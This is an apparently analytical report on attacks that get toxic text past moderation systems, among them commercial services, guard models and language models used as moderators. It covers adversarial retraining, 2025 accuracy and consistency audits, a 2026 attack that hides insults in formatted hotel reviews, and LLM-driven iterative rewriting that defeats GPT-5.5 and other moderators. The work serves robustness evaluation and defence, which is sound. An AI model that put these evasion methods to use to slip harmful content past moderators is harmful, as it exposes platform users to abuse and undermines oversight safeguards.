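NeMo missed few toxic texts but wrongly flagged many harmless ones, and Llama Guard did the opposite. OpenAI's service made fewer errors than Detoxify on both toxic and harmless texts, so its lower miss rate didn't come from flagging more. Hanu and Thewlis warn that Detoxify is likely to flag any comment containing profanity or insults, whatever the writer's intent, and this may have contributed to its false alarms.

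The harmless set, however, is a weaker test than the toxic one. The filters reduced it from 102,667 raw texts to 4,193, and the test portion based on Jigsaw comments has only 1,575. Zhu and colleagues report no human check of these texts, so some replacements may have turned harmless comments into real insults that detectors were right to flag. Detoxify was probably at a disadvantage here too, because the attacks again targeted models trained on similar comments. It flagged only 2.38% of the 126 altered harmless tweets, the same as OpenAI's service, while NeMo flagged 49.60%.

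### Retraining on the altered texts

Zhu and colleagues also used TaeBench for adversarial training. They trained the same DistilBERT model several times, adding different altered texts to the ordinary Jigsaw comments. The F1 scores are averages over toxic and harmless comments.

| Training data | F1 on clean text | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments only | 81.38% | 74.99% | 56.38% |
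| With unfiltered altered toxic texts | 79.24% | 16.55% | 76.31% |
| With TaeBench | 80.41% | 14.58% | 75.05% |
| With TaeBench and altered harmless texts | 81.87% | 12.66% | 65.52% |
| With the harmless texts repeated for balance | 82.04% | 16.29% | 53.02% |

The model trained only on Jigsaw comments missed 74.99% of the altered toxic texts. After training with both toxic and harmless altered texts, it missed 12.66%, while its F1 on clean text rose by only half a point. Only the training data differed between the two versions. Nobody could have inferred the large difference in missed texts from the two F1 scores alone.

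Adding TaeBench alone to the training data also increased false positives, raising the share of altered harmless texts that the model flagged from 56.38% to 75.05%. All the added texts were toxic, so the model may have learned to treat odd wording as a sign of toxicity, as Wang and colleagues' retrained model may have done. The problem barely showed on the clean test set, where F1 fell by about one point.

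Adding altered harmless texts to the training data reduced these false positives, even though there were few such texts. Among those based on Jigsaw comments, only about 1,500 were harmless, compared with nearly 198,000 toxic ones. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the harmless texts to balance the numbers, the false positive rate fell to 53.02%, slightly below where it had started. The miss rate was then 16.29%, about four percentage points above the best result. If a vendor says it trained its detector on adversarial text, buyers should therefore ask whether the training included harmless examples.

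Filtering the texts made less difference. Training on the same number of unfiltered texts gave nearly the same miss rate, though F1 was about one point lower. Morris and colleagues had found something similar with reviews. Training on TextFooler's original output lowered accuracy, but training on the stricter version's output did not.

Detoxify also improved with retraining. Its miss rate fell from 54.28% to 22.80% with TaeBench and the harmless texts, and its F1 fell from 84.04% to 82.95%. (Its reported false positive rates can't be compared with DistilBERT's. They fit a test on the 126 altered tweets, not the 1,575 altered comments.)

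The retrained models are probably less robust than these miss rates suggest. The training and test texts appear to come from the same 25 recipes, although Zhu and colleagues present the improvement as resistance to "unseen attacks". The test texts also targeted the original local models, so a new attack on the retrained ones would be a harder test.

Bespalov and colleagues ran that harder test by retraining their DistilBERT model on ToxicTrap's output and then attacking it again with ToxicTrap. The attack's success rate fell from 99.3% to 60.3%, while F1 stayed at 0.823. The attack also needed about twice as many queries and had to change 13% of the words instead of 7%. Retraining made the attack harder, but most of the insults the model caught could still be altered to get past it. The gap between 60.3% and TaeBench's 12.66% is large enough to be worrying, but it isn't a clean measure of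 how much a fixed test set overstates a retrained model's robustness, because the two studies added different texts to the training data.

The tweet model gained more from retraining on ToxicTrap's output, which lowered the attack's success rate from 72.2% to 11.2% and raised F1 slightly, from 0.730 to 0.738. When Bespalov and colleagues instead retrained the model on the output of five other attacks, including versions of TextBugger and DeepWordBug, ToxicTrap succeeded only 6.1% of the time, even though the model hadn't seen it in training. But this version, the most robust, also had the lowest F1 on clean tweets, at 0.685.

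## Audits of accuracy and consistency in 2025

The tests described so far all used text disguised to get past a detector. Two audits from 2025 measured how accurate commercial services are on several kinds of text and how consistent their results are when the wording changes slightly. Neither audit included a search for changes that would fool a particular service.

### Five services on four datasets

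Researchers presented the larger audit at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. It covered OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's older Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Perspective. The auditors sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They repeated two tests after a few months, the accuracy test and one that swaps identity terms, and got consistent results.

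The texts came from four public datasets. Civil Comments has long comments, 48 words on average, with mostly explicit hate, and HateXplain has short, explicit posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen contain mostly implicit hate, which works through stereotypes and hints. People wrote the SBIC texts, and a language model wrote many of the ToxiGen texts. For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the auditors kept only texts on which all annotators agreed. This removed borderline cases and probably raised every service's accuracy.

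The services use different categories, so the auditors picked the categories that best matched each dataset and took the highest score among them. The table shows accuracy, with ranks in brackets.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92.2% (1) | 70.2% (3) | 80.1% (1) | 70.4% (1) |
| OpenAI | 78.6% (3) | 78.0% (1) | 67.4% (2) | 70.3% (2) |
| Perspective | 87.8% (2) | 70.6% (2) | 60.1% (5) | 61.6% (4) |
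| Microsoft | 75.8% (4) | 69.0% (4) | 62.7% (4) | 59.8% (5) |
| Google Natural Language | 69.9% (5) | 66.4% (5) | 64.4% (3) | 62.7% (3) |

Perspective scored 18 points higher than Google's other service on Civil Comments but four points lower on SBIC. Amazon led OpenAI by almost 14 points on Civil Comments but trailed it by eight on HateXplain. These reversals are too large to be chance, although a few rankings depend on tiny gaps, such as the 0.1 points between Amazon and OpenAI on ToxiGen.

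The rank correlation between services' results is 0.9 for the two implicit datasets, 0.6 for the two explicit ones, and 0.1 to 0.5 for an explicit dataset paired with an implicit one. A service's rank on one kind of hate speech is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on the other.

This makes it hard to tell whether the more accurate service is also the more robust one. In an invented example, an attack shows Perspective to be the most robust of the five, followed by Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. This ranking's correlation with accuracy would be 0.9 on Civil Comments and −0.1 on SBIC. The same robustness results would therefore suggest a strong link or none, depending on which clean texts the tester used to measure accuracy.

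Training data may explain some of the differences. *Watching the Watchers*, a smaller 2024 version of the audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, suggests that Amazon probably trained its service on the Jigsaw comments, because it performed so much better on them than elsewhere. Jigsaw published Civil Comments, and its documentation for Perspective reports AUC scores of 0.97 to 0.99. The CHI auditors measured 0.97 on Civil Comments but 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets.

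The smaller audit also tested the services on MegaSpeech, a partly machine-written dataset, and their ranking changed again. OpenAI came first with 77.1%, followed by Google with 73.3%, Amazon with 72.8% and Microsoft with 70.6%. Hartmann and colleagues label these figures AUC, but they match the accuracy implied by the error rates. Google ranked second here but last on both explicit datasets in the later audit.

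Thresholds explain much of the change in rankings between datasets. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and by that measure Microsoft came fourth and Google last on all four datasets, while OpenAI came first on all but Civil Comments. With AUC, the correlations between datasets range from 0.6 to 1. On ToxiGen, Perspective had the second-best AUC but only the fourth-best accuracy, so a customer willing to lower the threshold could have got much better results. Some of the AUC figures are odd, however. Amazon's on SBIC (72.7%) is lower than its accuracy, which is unusual for a detector that bases its flags on its scores.

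The ranking of services also depends on which group the text is about. On ToxiGen, Perspective has a higher adjusted AUC than OpenAI when the target group is women (90% versus 82%) but a lower one when it is disabled people (82% versus 93%). *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) likewise found that moderation systems disagree about identical content, especially when it is about particular groups.

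### Which services flag too much, and which too little

In each cell of the next table, the first figure is the share of harmless texts flagged, and the second is the share of toxic texts missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 3.3% / 56.0% |
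| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |

OpenAI's figures for ToxiGen are a correction. The CHI paper prints 5.6% and 33.2%, which would mean an accuracy of about 81%, not the 70.3% it also prints. The 2024 version has 33.2% and 56.0%, which would mean 55%. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% fit both the accuracy and the F1 score, so a decimal point almost certainly slipped. The correction matters because it moves OpenAI from missing a third of ToxiGen's toxic statements to missing more than half. (The HateXplain error rates also imply that about 59% of those texts were toxic, although the auditors describe all four sets as balanced. Weighting toxic and harmless texts equally doesn't change the order.)

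Google Natural Language was the only service that over-flagged heavily throughout the audit. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The auditors tried several combinations of categories and saw the same tendency each time.

The other services flagged too much on one dataset and too little on another. OpenAI missed 9% of the toxic posts in HateXplain and 56% of the toxic statements in ToxiGen. Perspective flagged the least on ToxiGen, with almost no false alarms on harmless statements, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ones. An attacker could often have evaded Perspective by implying the hate rather than stating it outright, without disguising any of the text.

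### Swapping the group name

To measure how far the services lean on group names, the auditors took a sentence that mentions a marginalised group, replaced that word with its counterpart for a dominant group, and compared the scores. They used 34 such pairs, among them "gay" and "straight", "Muslim" and "Christian", and "women" and "men". The measure is

difference = score with the dominant group's name − score with the marginalised group's name

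so a negative number means that naming the marginalised group made the sentence look more hateful. They ran the test on 25,738 sentence pairs from simple templates and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain.

On average, the five services gave "Being Christian is fun" a score of 0.36 and "Being Muslim is fun" 0.42, a difference of −0.06. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of every service on both sets of sentences. The word "gay" had an average difference of −0.24, which is enough to change a verdict, since a harmless sentence that scores 0.35 with "straight" would score 0.59 with "gay". Terms for Latino people usually lowered the score a little.

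OpenAI's service was the least sensitive overall, and Amazon's was the most sensitive, mainly to words for Muslims and Jews. These two were also the most accurate, with Amazon first on three datasets and OpenAI first on the fourth, so high accuracy occurred with both the lowest and the highest sensitivity. The audit reports the remaining results only in a chart, so the accuracy and sensitivity rankings can't be compared in full.

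The test is a limited measure of consistency. Its template sentences average five words, so one word probably matters more than it would in an ordinary comment. The effect was also much smaller in hateful sentences, where other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum, and Amazon's bias against Muslim and Jewish terms vanished there. Since an evader starts from hateful text, sensitivity to group names in this test is better evidence about false alarms than about evasion.

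The auditors then used SHAP to find which words contributed to each service's errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen. SHAP hides words in various combinations to estimate how much each one contributed to the score. Words such as "gay" and "jews" were among the strongest contributors to false alarms. Of the 50 words or word groups that contributed most to Google's false alarms, 26 were names for groups of people.

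Two of the researchers also sorted about 2,000 errors by hand. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms in the sample, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Google's largest category, at 35%, was text that described a hateful subject without endorsing it. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, made up 10% of OpenAI's false alarms. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that newer systems, both dedicated moderation models and general-purpose language models, also had low agreement with human judgments about reclaimed slurs. Giving the models definitions improved some judgments and made others worse.

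The researchers thought that some of the apparent errors came from mislabelled texts. In their view, 2 to 13% of each service's false alarms were actually hateful, and 7 to 12% of the misses were not. This much mislabelling could easily change the ranks of services that are only a point or two apart.

Unusual spellings accounted for only 0 to 3% of the misses, and the auditors conclude that they gave the services less trouble than implicit hate did. But the small share doesn't show that the services handle unusual spellings well, because such spellings may be rare in the dataset. The auditors don't report how many toxic texts had them. If only 1% did, a service that missed all of those and half of the toxic texts overall would still have unusual spellings in just 2% of its misses. A service can therefore do well on clean text and have a serious weakness that barely affects its accuracy.

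### Rewording by translation and by chatbot

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested whether moderation services give the same verdict when a text is reworded. It covered OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Google Natural Language and Clarifai, with a threshold of 0.5 for all four. The texts were Jigsaw comments that mention gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, plus 1,147 political comments from Reddit.

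The texts were reworded in two ways. In back-translation, a program translated one randomly chosen sentence into German and back into English. In paraphrasing, the language model GPT-3.5 reworded the text. Paraphrasing probably changed the texts more, because back-translation left the rest of a long comment unchanged, including any insults there.

All four services kept most of their verdicts on the Jigsaw comments after back-translation. Paraphrasing the Reddit comments had a much bigger effect. OpenAI's service passed 65% of the comments it had originally flagged, and Perspective and Clarifai also passed more than half of theirs. Google's verdicts changed from flagged to safe about as often as from safe to flagged.

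Some of the verdicts changed because paraphrasing had made the comments harmless. Achara and Chhabra reread samples of harmful comments after paraphrasing and found that this had happened to 19 of 200 Jigsaw comments and 16 of 100 Reddit comments. If the Reddit rate applies to the comments that OpenAI flagged before paraphrasing, and OpenAI passed all those that became harmless, then it missed 49 of every 84 comments that were still harmful, or 58%. Because the sample is small, the figure could be a few points lower, but it would still be more than half.

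To rank the services, Achara and Chhabra use a different measure:

robustness error = |share of texts flagged before − share of texts flagged after|

On this measure, OpenAI's service had the largest error on every dataset. But the measure counts only the net change. If a service flags 500 of 1,000 texts, then passes 100 of those and flags 100 others, its error is zero although a fifth of its verdicts changed. Google's service is the most likely to have its error understated in this way, because its verdicts changed in both directions. The paper shows the actual rates of change only in charts, apart from the 35% for OpenAI.

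It also reports no accuracy figures, so its results alone can't show whether the more accurate services were more consistent. Three of its services also appear in the CHI audit, where their accuracy on Civil Comments was 87.8% for Perspective, 78.6% for OpenAI and 69.9% for Google. OpenAI, second of the three in accuracy, was the least consistent. Three services are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the audits used different samples and possibly different versions of the services. The cancelling changes also make Google's consistency ranking uncertain.

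The two audits seem to contradict each other about OpenAI's treatment of groups. The CHI auditors found it the least biased service, while Achara and Chhabra found it the least fair, with its largest disparities between sexual orientations. Achara and Chhabra's main measure compares the share of comments flagged for each group. If more of the comments about gay people in the dataset are hateful, an accurate service will flag more of them and look unfair. Their second measure compares comments of similar tone, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The swap test avoids it by changing only the name. Google's service came out as the fairest, with a score close to that of a baseline that flags texts at random and so treats groups equally without detecting toxicity.

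### A random rewording and a chosen one

Both audits measure average sensitivity, which is how much a service's output changes under a rewording that wasn't chosen for its effect. An attacker needs only one rewording that works, so the average is only a minimum for the success rate of an attacker who can try several, as with the error-finding rates from metamorphic testing. If a service misses one rewording in twenty and each attempt is independent, an attacker would get through 64% of the time with twenty tries and 92% of the time with fifty. Attempts aren't fully independent, because some insults are recognisable however they are phrased, so the actual rates would be lower. Reading the service's scores and adjusting the text accordingly would raise them, as happened with IBM's classifier, which mostly resisted DeepWordBug's random letter changes but not TextBugger's selected ones.

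An attacker can also put a space inside an insult or replace a letter with a symbol. Natural rewording, such as translating a sentence into German and back, never makes these changes. Perspective classified most text the same way after back-translation, but in the earlier metamorphic tests it missed more than half of the English abuse with a space or symbol inserted.

A bad result on random rewordings is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's service passed 65% of flagged comments after each was paraphrased once. The paraphrasing used no feedback from the service, and anyone with a chatbot could do the same. The result is still only a warning, because some paraphrases had removed the harm and some of the comments may already have been close to the threshold.

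Auditors could simulate an attack more closely by rewording each comment ten ways, having people discard the rewordings that are no longer toxic, and counting the comments for which the service fails to flag at least one of the rest. That would take about ten times as many queries. Some services in the CHI audit accepted only one query per second, and the word-by-word analysis of Perspective and Microsoft's service already took two weeks of continuous requests.

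## Thirteen moderation systems tested in 2026

The 2025 audits measured how services respond to rewordings chosen without regard to their effect on detection. Yang and colleagues, who presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, searched for texts that would evade detection. They report detection rates before and after an attack for ten systems, twice as many as in the TextBugger toxicity test.

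### The systems, the texts and the readers

The study covers thirteen systems from six vendors. Five are commercial moderation services: Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Azure AI Content Safety, Enkrypt AI's guardrails, and omni-moderation, the successor to the OpenAI model tested with TaeBench. Three are downloadable models built to screen text: Meta's Llama Guard 3 and two sizes of Google's ShieldGemma. The other five are general-purpose language models used as moderators: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0. Yang and colleagues ran older attacks against all thirteen. For ten of them, they also report detection rates on clean text and results for their new attack. The three exceptions are the smaller ShieldGemma, GPT-3.5 and Nova Lite.

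The toxic texts are 249 sentences of at most ten words from AdvBench, a collection from research on attacks against chatbots. The researchers labelled them as hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm or insults. For services that return a score, they used a threshold of 0.5.

The main comparison includes no ordinary harmless texts, so it measures detection rates, not accuracy. A language model that flagged nearly every text would have ranked first both before and after an attack, and NeMo Guardrails' many false alarms in TaeBench show that this is plausible.

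The new attack places toxic words inside a longer benign text, such as a hotel review, and uses layout to make them stand out to human readers.

To find out whether readers notice the harmful words, Yang and colleagues recruited 370 people through the recruitment site Prolific. The first 120 compared pairs of layouts and chose the one that made the toxic content easier to recognise. The other 250 read reviews in the 21 best layouts and typed any harmful words they found. After the researchers checked these answers, recognition averaged 80% and ranged from 72% to 92% depending on the layout. The detection rates given below for the new attack are for the layout with 92% recognition.

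### Clean detection and the older attack

TextBugger, one of the older attacks, alters the words that most affect a detector's score. The table shows how the ten systems performed before and after the attack. The clean figures are unweighted averages of the five category rates, calculated for this report, and rank 1 is best.

| System | Clean texts detected | Rank | Texts missed under TextBugger | Rank |
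|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97.5% | 1 | 5.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 2 | 7.6% | 2 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 91.5% | 3 | 16.9% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.3% | 4 | 18.9% | 4.5 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 90.8% | 5 | 18.9% | 4.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88.4% | 6 | 21.9% | 6 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 81.0% | 7 | 32.9% | 9 |
| Enkrypt AI | 80.0% | 8 | 24.9% | 7 |
| Perspective | 76.9% | 9 | 32.5% | 8 |
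| ShieldGemma 9B | 58.9% | 10 | 37.8% | 10 |

The two rankings are almost the same. Azure drops two places, Enkrypt and Perspective each gain one, and the rest keep their positions except for a tie. The squared rank differences add up to 6.5, which gives a rank correlation of 0.96. With ten systems, a match this close would almost never occur by chance.

Taken at face value, this is the best evidence so far that a buyer can judge robustness from results on clean text. It is far stronger than the 0.7 from the five detectors of 2018, which could have been due to chance.

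### Misses that came before the attack

The second measure in the table is the evasion rate, which includes texts that a system would have missed without the attack. If TextBugger had no effect, each system's evasion rate would equal its clean miss rate, and the correlation would be 1. A high correlation can therefore mean that systems that detect clean toxic text better are also more robust, or just that the attack had little effect.

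Perspective's results suggest the second explanation. It missed an average of 23% of the clean texts across the five categories, and 32.5% under the TextBugger attack. It probably would have missed most of the latter without any alteration.

The exact share is hard to calculate because the categories overlap. The percentages Yang and colleagues report for clean text imply 68 labels for hate, 114 for violence, 36 for sexual content, 44 for self-harm and 138 for insults. These total 400 labels for 249 texts, so many texts must belong to more than one category. Counted by label, Perspective missed 28% instead of 23%. The paper shows the overall clean rates only as bars in a chart.

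Whatever the overlap, Perspective missed at least 53 of the 249 texts when they were clean, because it missed 53 of the 138 insults. Its evasion rate of 32.5% under attack corresponds to 81 of the 249. If the texts it missed when clean stayed missed, they account for at least 65% of those 81, and TextBugger got at most 28 of the other 196 texts past Perspective, or 14%.

The same calculation works for the other systems, since all of them did worst on insults. For each of the ten, insults that the system missed even in their unaltered form make up at least 64% of the texts that escaped detection under TextBugger. The attack success rate was at most about 14% for each of them. In 2018, TextBugger succeeded against Perspective 60% of the time.

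The results for the other two older attacks suggest the same thing. Perspective missed 32.4% of texts under DeepWordBug, 32.5% under TextBugger and 32.8% under a version of TextFooler. Azure missed 32.9%, 32.9% and 33.7%. The three attacks choose and alter words in different ways, and in the 2018 experiments TextBugger succeeded nearly twice as often as DeepWordBug against Perspective. Since the miss rates here are almost the same for all three, most of the misses are probably clean misses, which the three attacks have in common.

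Modern systems may have become much harder to fool with misspellings, but the attacks may also have been weak. Yang and colleagues say only that they adapted the attacks with TextAttack, a software library of attack programs. If these were transfer attacks, prepared on some other model, they would probably have had weak results.

The correlation between clean detection and resistance depends on how one removes the clean misses, which are texts a system missed before the attack. The correlation is 0.96 with them included. Estimating them from the labels and converting each evasion rate into an attack success rate lowers it to −0.14, while using the category averages instead gives 0.24. Subtracting only the missed insults gives 0.85, but this still counts any other clean misses in the attack's total. The first two estimates also imply that ShieldGemma missed more texts when they were clean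 (41% to 46%) than after the attack (37.8%), which is impossible.

Counting only the texts that each system detected when clean would show whether better detectors are also more resistant to altered text. Nobody has done this yet, so the 0.96 supports only the conclusion that a system that misses few clean insults will also miss few under a weak attack. That is useful to a platform that mostly faces clumsy evasion, but it isn't evidence of greater resistance.

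Language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did well by this measure. Nova Lite and GPT-3.5 had evasion rates of 8.4% and 10.4% under TextBugger, lower than any of the dedicated services. The smaller ShieldGemma had the highest rate of all thirteen systems, 62.3%. The paper gives no clean rates for Nova Lite, GPT-3.5 or ShieldGemma, and no false positive rates on ordinary text for any of the language models, so their low evasion rates could come from accurate detection or from a tendency to flag too much.

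### Detection under the new attack

The new attack lowered detection rates far more than the older ones did. The table gives each system's lowest and highest detection rates across the five categories. The attacker had only one attempt per text.

| System | Clean texts detected | Detected under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 6.8–11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2.3–4.4% |
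| Amazon Comprehend | 78–97% | 0–4.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75–100% | 0–1.5% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 78–97% | 0–2.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 11.6–16.7% |
| Enkrypt AI | 65–97% | 0% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 0.9–5.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 45–75% | 0% |

After the attack, every system detected less than 17% of the texts in every category. Gemini 2.0 Flash had detected all the clean hate and self-harm texts, but now detected only 1.5% of the hate texts and none of the self-harm texts. Llama Guard 3 had detected at least three quarters of the clean texts in every category, but detected none after the attack. Azure was the most robust, although it ranked seventh on clean text.

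Misses on unaltered text can't explain these results, because detection was high before the attack and fell almost to zero under it. Calculated again from the category averages, the rank correlation between detection on unaltered text and detection under the new attack is 0.53. Chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in nine.

Azure strongly influences this figure. Among the other nine systems, the correlation is 0.78, which would be statistically significant. But many of the remaining ranks depend on very few texts. Counted by label, GPT-4o caught 12 of 400 and Amazon Comprehend 9, while three systems tied at zero. A buyer who relied on the clean results would have chosen Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which came second under attack but still missed about 90% of the toxic texts.

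It's also doubtful that Azure is the most robust of the ten. In a separate test on toxic texts of different lengths, Azure missed 97.3% of those with up to five words and 95.8% of those with six to ten. In the main comparison, which also used texts of at most ten words, it missed only 83% to 88%. In a further table, with shorter benign passages, it missed 98.8% of both groups. That table's caption names Azure Content Moderator, Microsoft's older product, so the researchers may have tested two different services. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between their evaluation settings and leave a finer analysis to later work.

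They also tested four free toxicity classifiers, two of them from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify.

| Free classifier | Clean texts detected | Detected under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary, English | 68.5% | 15% |
| RoBERTa-based | 67.8% | 16% |
| Unitary, multilingual | 67.5% | 18% |
| ParaDetox-based | 60.0% | 20% |

The two orderings are exact opposites. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because there are only four classifiers and the first three are within one point of each other on clean text. Still, these small classifiers caught more of the attacked texts than nine of the ten systems in the main comparison, although eight of those nine did better than all four on clean text. The classifiers may just flag more text overall, including harmless reviews.

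Detection falls further when an attacker can retry. Yang and colleagues report in their abstract that they got detection below 1% across the evaluated systems with three attempts per text, using layouts that at least 86% of participants recognised. The exceptions were the four free classifiers, which still caught 12% to 16% after three attempts.

### Changing the threshold

Yang and colleagues tested whether the 0.5 threshold explained these failures in Perspective and Azure. A hotel review containing a few toxic words could score 0.3, for example, and a platform could then catch it by lowering the threshold. At each threshold, the researchers measured the evasion rate and the accuracy on a set with equal numbers of benign and toxic texts.

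Even the best threshold helped only a little. Lowering it further caught more of the attacked texts but greatly reduced accuracy, because the services also began to flag benign texts. (The paper says that lowering the threshold "increases evasion rates". This must be a slip, since a lower threshold can only flag more texts.) The results appear only in a chart, so readers can't calculate how many false alarms a platform would have to accept for each additional detection.

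This test is useful because the main comparison lacks harmless texts, but the test covers only two systems. Nobody knows how much of the lost detection a more cautious setting could recover for the language models and the services that return a plain verdict.

The threshold also means something different for Azure, which assigns severity levels of 0, 2, 4 or 6. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they turned these levels into a score. If they divided the level by six, a threshold of 0.5 would flag only levels 4 and 6. If they applied 0.5 to the level itself, it would flag level 2 as well. Azure's rank on clean text could depend on this choice.

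### Short insults in long reviews

The toxic texts have at most ten words, and the benign reviews around them are more than twenty times as long. The reviews also give the highest possible rating, so they are full of praise. A toxicity score for the whole text could fall just because the toxic part is small, whatever the layout.

Yang and colleagues measured part of this effect on Perspective. When they scattered toxic words through a benign text, 70% of the texts evaded detection without visual cues and 99% with them. Perspective already misses about a quarter of the clean texts, so scattering and dilution account for roughly 45 percentage points of the evasion and the visual cues for about 29.

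A better control would separate dilution from scattering by pasting the whole toxic sentence into the middle of a review. If Perspective missed most of those texts too, the weakness would be ordinary dilution, and a platform could reduce it by scoring long comments one sentence at a time. That wouldn't help much if the attacker spread the words over several sentences.

The researchers also tested shorter reviews. Perspective still missed at least 94.6% of the texts at every setting, so dilution by benign text seems to explain little of the failure. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. The lowest setting appears to keep only 1% of the benign words, perhaps two or three per review, which leaves a text close to the original toxic sentence. Perspective catches about three quarters of the original sentences. Either the settings mean something else, or the formatting alone hid the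 toxic sentence.

The length of the reviews limits where the attack would work. Ten toxic words at a ratio of twenty to one need a text of about 210 words. According to the researchers' survey of formatting on five platforms, X allows 280 characters (about 50 words) in an ordinary post.

### What the service receives

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to a difference in how people and moderation systems read text. People see a page, while a moderation system processes a sequence of characters or word pieces and largely ignores how they look.

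That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for Perspective, where evasion rose from 70% to 99% when the researchers added the visual cues. Visual emphasis alone can't change the score of a service that receives only the words, so something in the submitted text must have changed, for example the characters, the formatting code around them or the position of the words. The paper doesn't state exactly what the researchers sent to each API.

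This matters because detection of the same attack can fail for different reasons. If a platform displays formatting but sends only plain words to the moderation service, the service can't detect the insult that readers see, so the platform has to change what it sends. If the platform also sends the formatting code, the service has the information it needs to detect the emphasis, and the vendor is at fault if the service misses the insult. If a site strips all formatting before publication, readers would see a review with some odd words in it. Many would presumably miss the insult, so a detector that let it through would have done little harm.

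Yang and colleagues briefly discuss the last case, saying that an attacker could fall back on emphasis that survives as ordinary text, which about 80% of participants still recognised. They don't report separate detection rates for this fallback, though those rates would be the most useful for judging services that receive plain text.

Testers could separate these possibilities by sending each service the plain words, the words with their formatting code, and a picture of the finished page. *SinoGlyphBench* similarly supplies its disguised Chinese texts as characters and, where possible, as rendered images. Pictures might not help the existing services, though. OpenAI's omni-moderation accepts images, but its hate and harassment categories work only on text. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) also found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that simple changes to a picture can get it past commercial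 image moderation.

### Readers who knew what to look for

The claim that people can still read the insults depends on the user studies, in which every participant had been warned about harmful language. In the second round, all 21 texts each participant saw contained something toxic. After a few texts, an attentive participant would have learned to look for emphasised words, which somebody scrolling past hotel reviews on a phone might not do.

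Yang and colleagues recognised this problem and ran two further surveys with the same warning but only benign texts. Participants wrongly reported harmful content in 2.7% of 2,440 judgments in one survey and 3.4% of 2,500 in the other, so the warning evidently didn't make people imagine insults. Participants in the main study also had to type the words they had found, which rules out most guessing.

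Neither check shows how many unwarned readers would notice the words. The researchers say that the recognition rates apply to informed and attentive readers. A study could measure the rate among ordinary readers by asking people whether a review was helpful, and only afterwards whether they had found anything in it offensive. The services' detection rates wouldn't change, but if only a third of ordinary readers noticed the insult, a service's failure to detect it would matter less than the comparison with 92% suggests.

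The recognition rate among casual readers is not the only one that matters, because the target of an insult may be more alert than a stranger, and an attacker can tell friends where to look.

### Retests and newer models

No vendor appears to have replied publicly to the study, and nobody appears to have repeated the new attack on the same systems. Yang and colleagues didn't notify the six vendors before submitting the paper. They argued that no single company could fix a weakness common to all of them, and promised to contact the vendors once the paper was accepted. They don't report testing a repaired detector, but they expect that training on altered texts would help older classifiers and that instructions in a prompt would not generalise well.

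*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence about OpenAI's service, from a different attack. It repeated a 2025 study of how well detectors recognise hate speech written by language models. The researchers generated 16,524 texts with nine models and kept the 10,953 that were not refusals. They found omni-moderation slightly more robust to automated attacks than OpenAI's older text-moderation model.

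This comes close to a before-and-after test of a single vendor. OpenAI had announced omni-moderation as the more accurate model, so accuracy and robustness seem to have risen together in this upgrade, though the accuracy claim is OpenAI's own. The labels add some uncertainty because Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to assign them. On a sample of 900 texts, its labels matched those of human annotators 87.6% of the time. It labeled 58 harmless texts hateful and 19 hateful texts harmless, so some of a detector's apparent misses on this collection are correct decisions. Both OpenAI models were tested against the same labels, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either result alone.

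The most detailed test of newer language models used as moderators is in Chinese. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started from 5,002 disguised messages, including advertising, gambling, spam, pornography and abuse, that had evaded moderation on real platforms until users reported them. The researchers grouped similar messages into 229 clusters and had a language model develop a rewriting strategy for each cluster over twelve rounds. In each round, the model was shown which rewrites the moderator had blocked, and it kept a new strategy only if it worked better than the last. A rewrite counted as a success if it passed the moderator and a model judged that its harmful meaning was still recognisable.

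| Moderator | Success rate, all categories | Success rate, abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 57.4% |
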